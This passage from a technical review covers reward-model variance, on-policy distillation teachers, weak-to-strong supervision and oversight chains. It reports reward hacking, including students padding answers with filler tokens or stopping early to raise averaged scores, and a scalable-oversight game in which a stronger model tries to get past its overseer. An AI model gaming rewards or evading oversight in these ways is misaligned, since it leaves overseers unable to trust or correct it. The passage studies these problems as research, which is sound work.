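because squaring a probability never makes it larger. If the variance is close to zero, the update is too. Earlier work had proved a similar limit for language models, which build answers token by token from shared weights.

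Razin and colleagues show that low variance also limits how fast the updates can change, so they can't grow quickly after a small first update. They conclude that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is now the average variance over the training prompts at the start. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The limit applies to increases in the true quality of the answers as well as in the reward model's scores.

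They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast, and that two reward models can each be better for a different group of policies. These two proofs assume one logit per answer, and all the proofs assume exact updates, which real training only estimates from samples. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach well and others badly, but the proofs don't imply that accuracy is harmful.

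Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so a fair comparison has to put the reward models on a common scale first. Rescaling wouldn't help the accurate model in the example, because the gap between its score for A and its other scores takes up most of its range.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences between their scores by the scores' standard deviation. For a group containing only B and C, both reward models would then give exactly the same signal, and the slowdown would disappear. But when real scores differ by only 0.01, much of the difference may be noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the noise too. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, for their main experiments, and repeated some of their other experiments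 with GRPO.

The problem is also specific to training. If a developer instead samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the size of the differences between scores has no effect, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Experiments with reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a known true reward, so they used ArmoRM, a strong open reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, rather than from other models' answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed closer together, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance.

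| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, even ArmoRM, which defined the true reward, did worse than one of the reward models trained to imitate it. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

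These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative correlation depends partly on the squeezed model, which nobody would build in practice. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so those five can't show which made the difference.

The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and were especially prone to reward hacking.

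Taking half the pairs from the policy also appears to be an easy way to improve the reward model. In the table, it raised the variance from 0.314 to 0.555 and accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 64.0%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have missed the improvement.

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains by its own measure, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward. The reward model that produced the largest true gain differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one.

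None of these experiments varied the labeler's strength, and Razin and colleagues distinguish their result from the capacity gap in distillation. A stronger labeler could raise or lower the variance. Labels that the reward model can learn should spread out the scores of the policy's answers, while labels that it can neither learn nor predict through a shortcut should bring those scores closer together.

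### Training data for reward models and for policies

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch between reward-model benchmarks and the quality of trained policies. They collected answers to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and compared ways of choosing the two answers in each preference pair. In most cases, Qwen3-235B labeled the data, rating every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs twice, once as a reward model and once as a policy with DPO.

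The table shows gains over the untrained model. The policy's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's score comes from RewardBench 2.

| How the pair was chosen | Gain as a policy | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two strong answers (Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Largest likely difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
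| Qwen3-32B's answer over Qwen3-0.6B's, without a labeler | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The pairs from the two Qwen3 models made the best policy and by far the worst reward model. The most uncertain comparisons made a good reward model but hardly improved the policy. These differences are well above the 0.008 and 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful, though much of the Qwen3 pairs' advantage came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Developers therefore can't rely on a reward-model benchmark to identify which preference data will train the best policy.

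The methods that paired two strong answers gave weak results on both measures, while choosing pairs with a large likely difference in quality worked well on both. Separation therefore matters in the data too, though these results don't test reward variance.

### On-policy distillation

A large language model can also score a student's answers token by token. In ordinary distillation, the student usually learns from fixed text, often written by the teacher. When the student later writes its own text, it makes mistakes that this text never contained and has to continue from them. On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores every token. The score for token $y_t$ is

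$$f_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give the token after the same preceding text. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61 and training makes it less likely. Over many answers, raising these scores brings the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

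The method is now common, and the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. It gives a signal at every token, whereas a reward model usually gives one score for the whole answer. But the signal measures how likely the teacher would be to write the same words, so a correct step in an unfamiliar style can get a low score.

### Compatible reasoning patterns

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the stronger of two teachers was useless. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The weaker teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was that same model after other researchers had given it more reinforcement learning. The stronger teacher, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-7B, was slightly better at mathematics.

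With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student closed more than 80% of its performance gap with the teacher on three mathematics competitions. With R1-Distill-7B, it didn't improve at all. The share of the student's most likely next tokens that were also among the teacher's most likely rose from about 72% to 91% in successful training, but barely changed in the failed run.

A second comparison used two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. One had started from the same kind of untuned base model as the student, and its likely tokens overlapped more with the student's. That teacher produced the better student. The overlap became similar in the two runs later in training, but the difference in accuracy remained.

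Another result in the same paper is evidence that a capacity gap did not cause R1-Distill-7B's failure. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is R1-Distill-7B after further reinforcement learning. It is the same size and better at mathematics, yet it taught the same 1.5-billion-parameter student much more effectively. Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Distill-7B had little new to teach the student because both had learned from the same data, while the further training gave the Skywork model new abilities to pass on.

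One test of this idea used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the model the student had been before reinforcement learning, the student lost everything it had gained from that training. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though that teacher was much more accurate than R1-Distill-1.5B and scored higher than the student.

Given one correct and one incorrect answer from the student, R1-Distill-7B would give the correct one a higher average score per token about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. The larger teacher thus resembles the accurate reward model that teaches slowly. Li and colleagues suggest that its scores pulled the student in different directions at different tokens and largely cancelled out, leaving only small updates. The updates were smaller, but the researchers didn't measure the directions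 of these pulls, so this remains a hypothesis.

Two changes improved training. In the first, the student learned from 200,000 answers written by the teacher before on-policy distillation began, which brought their styles closer together. In the second, the researchers used the prompts, or just the prompt format, from the teacher's training.

### The strongest of four teachers

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers for the student Qwen3-1.7B-Base: the ordinary post-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and both of these after more training in mathematics with GRPO. Qwen3-4B-GRPO was the strongest of the four, but the paper describes it as the least effective teacher. Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO produced the best final student.

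The failure looks milder in the final results than in that description. The paper's text says that the student of Qwen3-4B-GRPO stayed near 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The table of final results gives 13.5% for what appears to be the same method, against 13.7% with the weaker teacher. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

| Treatment of the teacher's scores | Student of Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | Student of Qwen3-4B-GRPO |
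|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Cut off at fixed limits | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| Compressed with a logarithm | 30.4 | 26.8 |

The teachers averaged 50.2 and 65.4, and the student averaged 4.5 before distillation. The stronger teacher improved the student a great deal, but less than the weaker one did. The difference was only half a point when the researchers limited extreme scores.

Wang and colleagues explain the order of the teachers by what they call informativeness, which is the teacher's average score per token on the student's correct answers minus its average on the incorrect ones. Informativeness stayed negative for Qwen3-4B-GRPO, meaning that it scored incorrect answers higher on average. For Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO, it began negative and later became positive, and the student then improved quickly. Qwen3-4B-GRPO's failure differs from the one Li and colleagues observed, where the unsuccessful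 teacher scored correct answers higher.

The researchers then changed the student to the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. With extreme scores cut off, the stronger teacher now produced slightly better results, averaging 34.4 over four competitions against 33.4 for the weaker one. Nearly all of the difference came from AIME 2025. Both students have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why the order changed. The new student's earlier training probably led it to write answers that the strong teacher could score more sensibly.

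A student can also exploit the way its scores are averaged. Suppose 100 tokens of wrong reasoning score −2 on average. If the student adds 900 filler tokens that score 0, the answer's average rises to −0.2, although the answer is just as wrong. Wang and colleagues saw some students write until they reached the length limit, and others stop after a safe opening sentence, while their average scores kept rising and their accuracy fell.

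### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often teachers' scores favoured a student's incorrect answer over its correct answer to the same question. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. The table shows the results for each teacher.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
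| Common sense (CSQA) | 36.7% | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics (one of two sets) | 36.3% | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 47.6% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| Graduate-level knowledge (superGPQA) | 59.7% | 61.5% | 65.6% |

Larger teachers were slightly more reliable on common sense and mathematics but less reliable on the hardest questions, where all three did worse than a coin toss. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student, the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter teachers both had an error rate of about 38% on superGPQA, so the increase in errors with teacher size may be specific to Qwen.

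Each score in this test is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. A longer answer gives the teacher and student more chances to disagree, so some of the preference for wrong answers could be a preference for short ones. The test also doesn't show what a student would learn from these scores.

In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues did train students. They fine-tuned teachers to write either more or less like the student while staying good at their tasks. Students learned more from the closer teachers than from ordinary distillation, but their performance collapsed with the more distant ones, even though those teachers still did well on the tasks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made models, because the researchers changed how well the teacher matched the student.

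### When the student's mistakes confuse the teacher

A teacher has to score text it wouldn't have written, and this gets harder as the student's mistakes accumulate. Li and colleagues had a teacher, JustRL-1.5B, take over partway through its student's answers. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, it was right 37 percentage points more often than the student. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points.

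The problem is worse when the student uses tools, because one bad tool call can put a false result into the text that everything afterwards depends on. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to solve problems using Python, combining on-policy distillation with rewards for correct answers. For the smaller student, replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered average accuracy across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

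Their remedy is to give less weight to steps where the two models disagree strongly. If $d_k$ is the average size of the difference between their log-probabilities in step $k$, the weight works out as

$$w_k = \min\left(\frac{d_1}{d_k},\ 1.2\right)$$

for every step after the first, which has a weight of 1. A step with four times as much disagreement as the first one gets a quarter of the weight. If the student recovers from a mistake and the disagreement shrinks, the weight rises again.

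With this change, the 14-billion-parameter teacher gave better results than the 4-billion one for both students. The student could benefit from the stronger teacher's knowledge only when training gave less weight to the scores for steps that had gone wrong. The weighting also helped with the 4-billion teacher, raising the smaller student's average from 20.0% to 24.2% and the larger one's from 36.3% to 43.0%.

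Setting all the weights to 1 should reproduce the original method, but the paper reports 34.7% for the larger student with those weights and 36.3% with the original method. A difference of a point or two in these averages may mean little, but the gains from the weights are larger than that. Dropping all the teacher's scores after the first mistake gave 31.9%, worse than keeping them all, so the teacher's guidance was still useful on many of the later steps.

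### The student's size

A training run shows whether a teacher helped, but not at which tokens. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) checked this without training. At points where the student could continue in several ways, they had it finish the answer many times from each possible next token and counted how often it was right. They used these counts to calculate the update that would most improve the student's chance of success. They then measured how closely the teacher's update pointed in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1.

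The table shows average agreement on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. In the last two rows, the teacher is the student itself with a correct solution added to the prompt.

| Teacher | Student with 0.6 billion parameters | Student with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Student shown a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.028 |
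| Student shown a summary of one | 0.041 | 0.050 |

The smaller student got better guidance from itself than from any larger model. The researchers think a very small model can't use a much larger model's reasoning. The larger student got its best guidance from Qwen3-8B, but the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.035, so the order of its top teachers could be due to chance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, each student did best with a version of itself as the teacher. The results don't show guidance getting steadily worse for either student as teachers grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

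All the averages are close to zero because helpful and harmful tokens nearly cancel out. Some of the disagreement is only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". Guidance was better on incorrect answers. For the larger student on BoolQ, the agreement was 0.058 on incorrect answers and 0.001 on correct ones, where the student had little left to gain.

### Scoring results instead of tokens

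A teacher that judges only the result doesn't need to share the student's style. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to train a small network that searches a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The network chooses which links to follow and writes no text. After each search, the language model gives a score of 1 if the facts the network found support an answer, 0.5 if they are relevant but not sufficient, and 0 if they are no use.

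The researchers compared the language model's scores with a simple rule that gives a point for reaching the right entry. For a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, the rule rewards any path that ends at Paris, even if nothing along the way shows that the tower is there. The language model's scores led to better answers from the complete question-answering system. Even a small language model could match or beat the rule as a scorer.

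Here a much larger teacher helped a tiny student, and the scorer didn't need to be especially strong. The rule also did a poor job of separating better searches from worse ones. The network had trouble learning when the rule was its only source of reward, so Mikhaylov and colleagues added a small bonus for getting closer to the right entry. The language model's scores needed no such bonus, perhaps partly because their middle grade can separate a promising search from a hopeless one even when both fail.

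### What the two kinds of score have in common

A reward model scores whole answers and a distillation teacher scores tokens, but both act on the student in the same way. Armandpour and colleagues show that, at each point in an answer, the average update to the logit of token $j$ has the form

$$p_j\,(f_j - \bar{f})$$

in both kinds of training, with $\bar{f}$ as the student's average. In reinforcement learning, $f_j$ is the chance that the answer succeeds after that token. In on-policy distillation, it is the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities. This is the formula from the three-answer example with tokens in place of answers.

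Scores therefore help only if they differ among the answers the student currently gives. If all the answers score the same, $f_j - \bar{f}$ is zero and the student doesn't change. If the continuation that the teacher scores highest is one the student almost never writes, $p_j$ is close to zero and the score has little effect. A student that gives the right next step a probability of 0.001 gets only a very small push towards it, even if the teacher's score strongly favours it.

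Separation is necessary, but the scores must also favour better answers, which Qwen3-4B-GRPO's did not, and their effects at different tokens must not cancel out. A stronger teacher can fail in any of these ways, but size was at most part of the problem. In most of these experiments, the cause was a poor match between teacher and student, which further training or a change in the weights could improve.

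A developer can check most of this before training. The policy writes perhaps ten answers to each of several hundred prompts, and each candidate reward model scores them on a common scale. The developer then compares the reward models by the variance of their scores and by how often they score the better answer higher on a sample with trusted labels. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, these two measures together predicted the early gains better than either alone.

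The check is worth repeating during training because the variance changes with the policy. Once the policy in the three-answer example writes B 99% of the time, the flawed model's variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01. By then the policy has almost stopped learning, though it still doesn't write A.

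## Oversight chains as capability gaps widen

A reward model is usually part of an oversight chain, a sequence in which each person or model supervises the next. For example, people train and check a frontier model, the frontier model labels preference pairs for a small reward model, and the reward model scores the answers of a policy that may be much larger, as it was in InstructGPT. Only some links in such a chain have a strong teacher and a weak student.

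### Downward and upward supervision

Supervision runs downward when a frontier model labels data for a small reward model or a safety classifier (a small model that flags harmful text). It runs upward when a weaker model or a person trains or judges a stronger model. The capacity gap is a finding about downward supervision. It can't simply be applied to upward supervision, because there the student is stronger than the teacher.

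In downward supervision, the teacher is usually right when teacher and student disagree, so the student loses accuracy when it fails to copy the teacher. In upward supervision, the student may be right, and a strong student that copied a weak teacher perfectly would be no better than the teacher. The distillation scaling law includes this ceiling, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some students outperforming their teachers.

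When a stronger model teaches a weaker one, the capability gap widens as the teacher improves, whereas when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, the gap widens as the student improves and the supervisor stays the same. The distillation experiments that strengthened the teacher for a fixed small student therefore can't show what happens when a fixed supervisor oversees increasingly strong students.

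### How much a weak supervisor can recover

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied upward supervision at OpenAI by having small models stand in for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

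$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and the preference pairs that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student, and each model labelled data for the next.

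| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of two intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | about 25% at the widest gap, often above 50% for the largest students | small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | clear improvement |
| ChatGPT preference pairs | about 10%, almost never above 20% | no improvement |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but reward models recovered the smallest share of the performance gap (PGR). The intermediate models helped in chess because PGR fell as the gap widened, so several short steps recovered more than one long one. On the other two tasks, PGR didn't fall as the gap widened, so shorter steps had little benefit. The teacher assistants in image classification made a strong teacher's answers easier to learn, whereas a model in an upward chain has to produce better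 labels than the ones it learned from.

Part of the problem was that students learned to imitate their supervisors' mistakes. When the capability gap was wide, a student's accuracy on preference pairs often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to learn these mistakes. Larger students reproduced fewer of them than smaller ones. Stanton and colleagues had found that networks often fail to match their teachers, which can be useful when the teacher is the weaker model.

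Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. At the widest gap on the language questions, this raised performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward models, it helped to first train the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring the labels. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required correct labels that a developer in this position wouldn't have.

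"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why supervising future models could be harder than its experiments suggest. The large models it tested had read plenty of human writing about similar tasks, so the small models supervising them may only have had to bring out what they already knew. Future models will also be good at predicting human judgements, so they could copy human mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's.

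### A better method, and its limits

The poor result for reward models depended partly on the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter student on chat preferences. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 97% after five more days.

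The agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring, so some of the 97% probably comes from fitting to that test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also reached 94% on checking mathematics and 47% on checking code, two tasks on which the agents had not searched for methods. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

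Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates which weak labels are likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's own preferences for those. It had reached 78% in the small experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers found that Sonnet 4's untrained preferences on the production data were too slight to correct many labels. They had asked it to choose between A and B immediately, and its preferences might have been clearer if they had let it reason first.

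### Weak labels and unfamiliar preferences

A reward model also has to work on answers unlike those it learned from. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors had 1 billion parameters (Llama) or 1.7 billion (Qwen3), and the students had 8 billion.

For each dataset, the supervisor trained on correct labels for half the data, then gave soft labels to the other half for the student to learn from. Le and colleagues tested the student on unseen pairs from the same dataset and from the other two datasets on the same theme. The table shows how many percentage points the students fell short of strong models trained on correct labels.

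| Training method | Shortfall on the same dataset | Shortfall on other datasets | Part of the latter due to weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| With the confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| With anchoring | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

Weak labels account for only a small part of the shortfall on other datasets. About 5.2 points remain even when the strong model learns from correct labels. That loss comes from the change of dataset, so developers would also face it with human or frontier labels.

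In the published results for ordinary training, students beat their supervisors by an average of 1.2 points on the dataset they had trained on and 2.4 points on the others. Both models did worse on unfamiliar data, but the large one usually declined less.

Le and colleagues propose anchoring, which adds a penalty when the student's internal representation of an answer moves away from the one it had before training. The penalty is meant to preserve general knowledge that a narrow set of labels might overwrite. When the Llama student trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, anchoring raised its lead over the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 to 8.2 points. The Qwen student finished 2.6 points behind its supervisor in the same setup.

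These experiments cover fairly narrow gaps. Dividing the students' gains by their PGRs shows that the strong models trained on correct labels beat the supervisors by only 0.1 to 5.3 points. PGR becomes unreliable when the gap is that small, and one student that gained 0.8 points had a PGR of about 1,000%. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and annotators, so the study can't show which difference caused the loss.

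### Learning from what a weak teacher learned

In ordinary on-policy distillation, a weak teacher holds a strong student back once the student has caught up. Two methods from 2026 avoid this by using only the change that training made in the weak teacher.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and subtract one set of logits from the other. They add the difference to the logits of the student's own starting model:

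$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student's start}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{small, after}} - z_{\text{small, before}})$$

The student then distils from this artificial teacher. If training changed the small model's logits for two tokens from (3, 1) to (2, 3), the difference is (−1, 2). With $\alpha = 1$, a student that started at (2, 1) gets a target of (1, 3) and learns to prefer the second token. Errors that the small model made both before and after training largely cancel out.

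*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, to compute an update for the student's logits. The method splits this update into a part along the weak teacher's change and a part at right angles to it, then multiplies the first part by 1.5. If the update is (3, 4) and the teacher's change points along the first axis, the new update is (4.5, 4). Once training is under way, the result is the same if the teacher's change points the opposite way. The teacher affects which part of the update grows, but only the verifier's rewards determine whether a token becomes more or less likely.

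| Experiment | Weak teacher | Student before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | 48.8 | 17.0 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| Yu and colleagues, code | 61.5 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 60.9 |
| Park and colleagues, mathematics | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Park and colleagues, logic and puzzles | 44.7 | 5.0 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
| Park and colleagues, code | 38.2 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
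| Park and colleagues, visual tool use | 67.7 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

The new method beat ordinary on-policy distillation in all six rows and the weak teacher in four. Park and colleagues average their students' scores over five points in training, so those figures depend on how fast a student learns as well as how well it finally performs.

In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that solved 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88%, so the teacher's own accuracy didn't limit the student's. Better-trained teachers generally made the student learn faster, so there was no sign of a capacity gap in this direction. The method also worked when the teacher was larger than the student. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 0.6-billion-parameter student averaged 49.4% on the same puzzles over the course of training, compared with 20.2% for ordinary on-policy distillation.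 Like other training on scores, the method stops working when all of a student's answers earn the same reward.

No program can check which of two poems is better, so Park and colleagues' method doesn't carry over directly to most preferences. One of Yu and colleagues' experiments comes closer to what a reward model would need, because it used no reinforcement learning or checked answers. They subtracted the logits of an ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model from those of an ordinary 4-billion-parameter one. The two models scored 1.7 and 14.9 in mathematics, yet the 8-billion-parameter student improved from 17.0 to 23.0. They didn't test the method on preferences. The student also ran in a mode that skips long written reasoning, so some of the gain may be ability it already had.

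### Success rates as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They rate models separately in each role on the Elo scale from chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

so a 400-point disadvantage leaves it with a 9% chance. In their model, skill in a role stays flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. They measure general ability by a model's rating on Arena.

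Debate was one of four games tested. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third judged which was right. On three of four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were about as hard to judge as weaker ones. This is encouraging for oversight because it means better debaters don't cancel out the benefit of a better judge.

With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate for debate was 51.7%, only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, where guessing almost never works, the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

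Engels and colleagues then calculate what happens if developers cross a wide gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer for the next. Every step has to succeed. If ability pays off equally in both roles, one Arena point for one point in the game, the chance of success over $n$ equal steps is

$$P(n) = \left(1+10^{(G/n-b)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

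where $G$ is the whole gap in general ability and $b$ is the overseer's advantage in the game against an opponent of equal ability. These are the results for a gap of 800 points:

| Steps | Overseer has no advantage | Overseer has a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Small steps help only if the overseer would be favoured against an equal. Without that advantage, the overseer has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, so adding steps makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. With it, four steps work much better than one, but eight work less well than four because there are more chances to fail. As the advantage grows, the best step size approaches about 174 points.

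The researchers played only single steps and calculated the rest. They assumed that outcomes are independent and that a model that passes one step is a fully trustworthy overseer in the next. They caution that mistakes in real oversight could build up or fade from one step to the next.

### Errors along a chain

Preference labels allow a more forgiving calculation, because a second mistake can undo the first. Suppose each model in a chain agrees with the one before it on a fraction $p$ of pairs, and its disagreements are equally likely for either label and independent of earlier ones. The last model agrees with the original supervisor whenever the label has flipped an even number of times. After $k$ links, this happens with probability

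$$\frac{1+(2p-1)^k}{2}$$

Two links that are each 90% accurate give a chain that is 82% accurate, which is better than a single direct link at 80%. Both links preserve the correct label on 81% of pairs, and on another 1% the second model reverses the first one's mistake. Four links that are each 95% accurate give 83%.

To match the direct link, two links need 88.7% agreement each, so the intermediate model has to cut the disagreement at each link almost in half. Four links need 94.0% each. Long chains can also drift even when every link looks good. With ten links at 95% agreement, the last model agrees with the original supervisor on only 67% of pairs.

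In this example, the chain beats the direct link only because independent mistakes sometimes cancel. If later models never reverse an earlier mistake, the disagreements add up, so two links at 90% and four links at 95% both give exactly 80%, the same as the direct link.

Accuracy can also rise along the chain, because it depends more on where the models disagree than on how often. Suppose the first model is right in 90% of cases, and the second agrees with it in 90% of cases. If the second disagrees only to correct the first model's errors, it is right in every case.

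### Shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether models tend to make the same mistakes. A simple version of their measure compares how often two models are right or wrong together, $c$, with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies, $c_0$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and $\kappa$ is 0. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. A model checking the other's answers would then miss more than half of the other's mistakes instead of a tenth.

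Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. If this continues, it will become less safe to assume that models err independently as they improve, and checking one frontier model with another will catch fewer errors than their separate accuracies suggest.

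Similarity also affects judging. When nine models judged other models' written answers, they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged models' accuracy.

When a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the student gained more if the two models made different mistakes. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the similarity of their mistakes had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain. Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, and controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35. A weaker supervisor can evidently still teach a strong model something new. The weakly supervised student correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct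 labels.

These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested the effect of making a model's mistakes more distinctive while keeping its ability the same. They also seem to conflict with a result from on-policy distillation, where a teacher did better if its likely tokens overlapped with the student's. The two are compatible if overlap in wording makes a teacher's scores usable while overlap in mistakes leaves the teacher with nothing to correct. An ideal intermediate overseer might write like its student but have learned from different data.

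### Intermediate overseers

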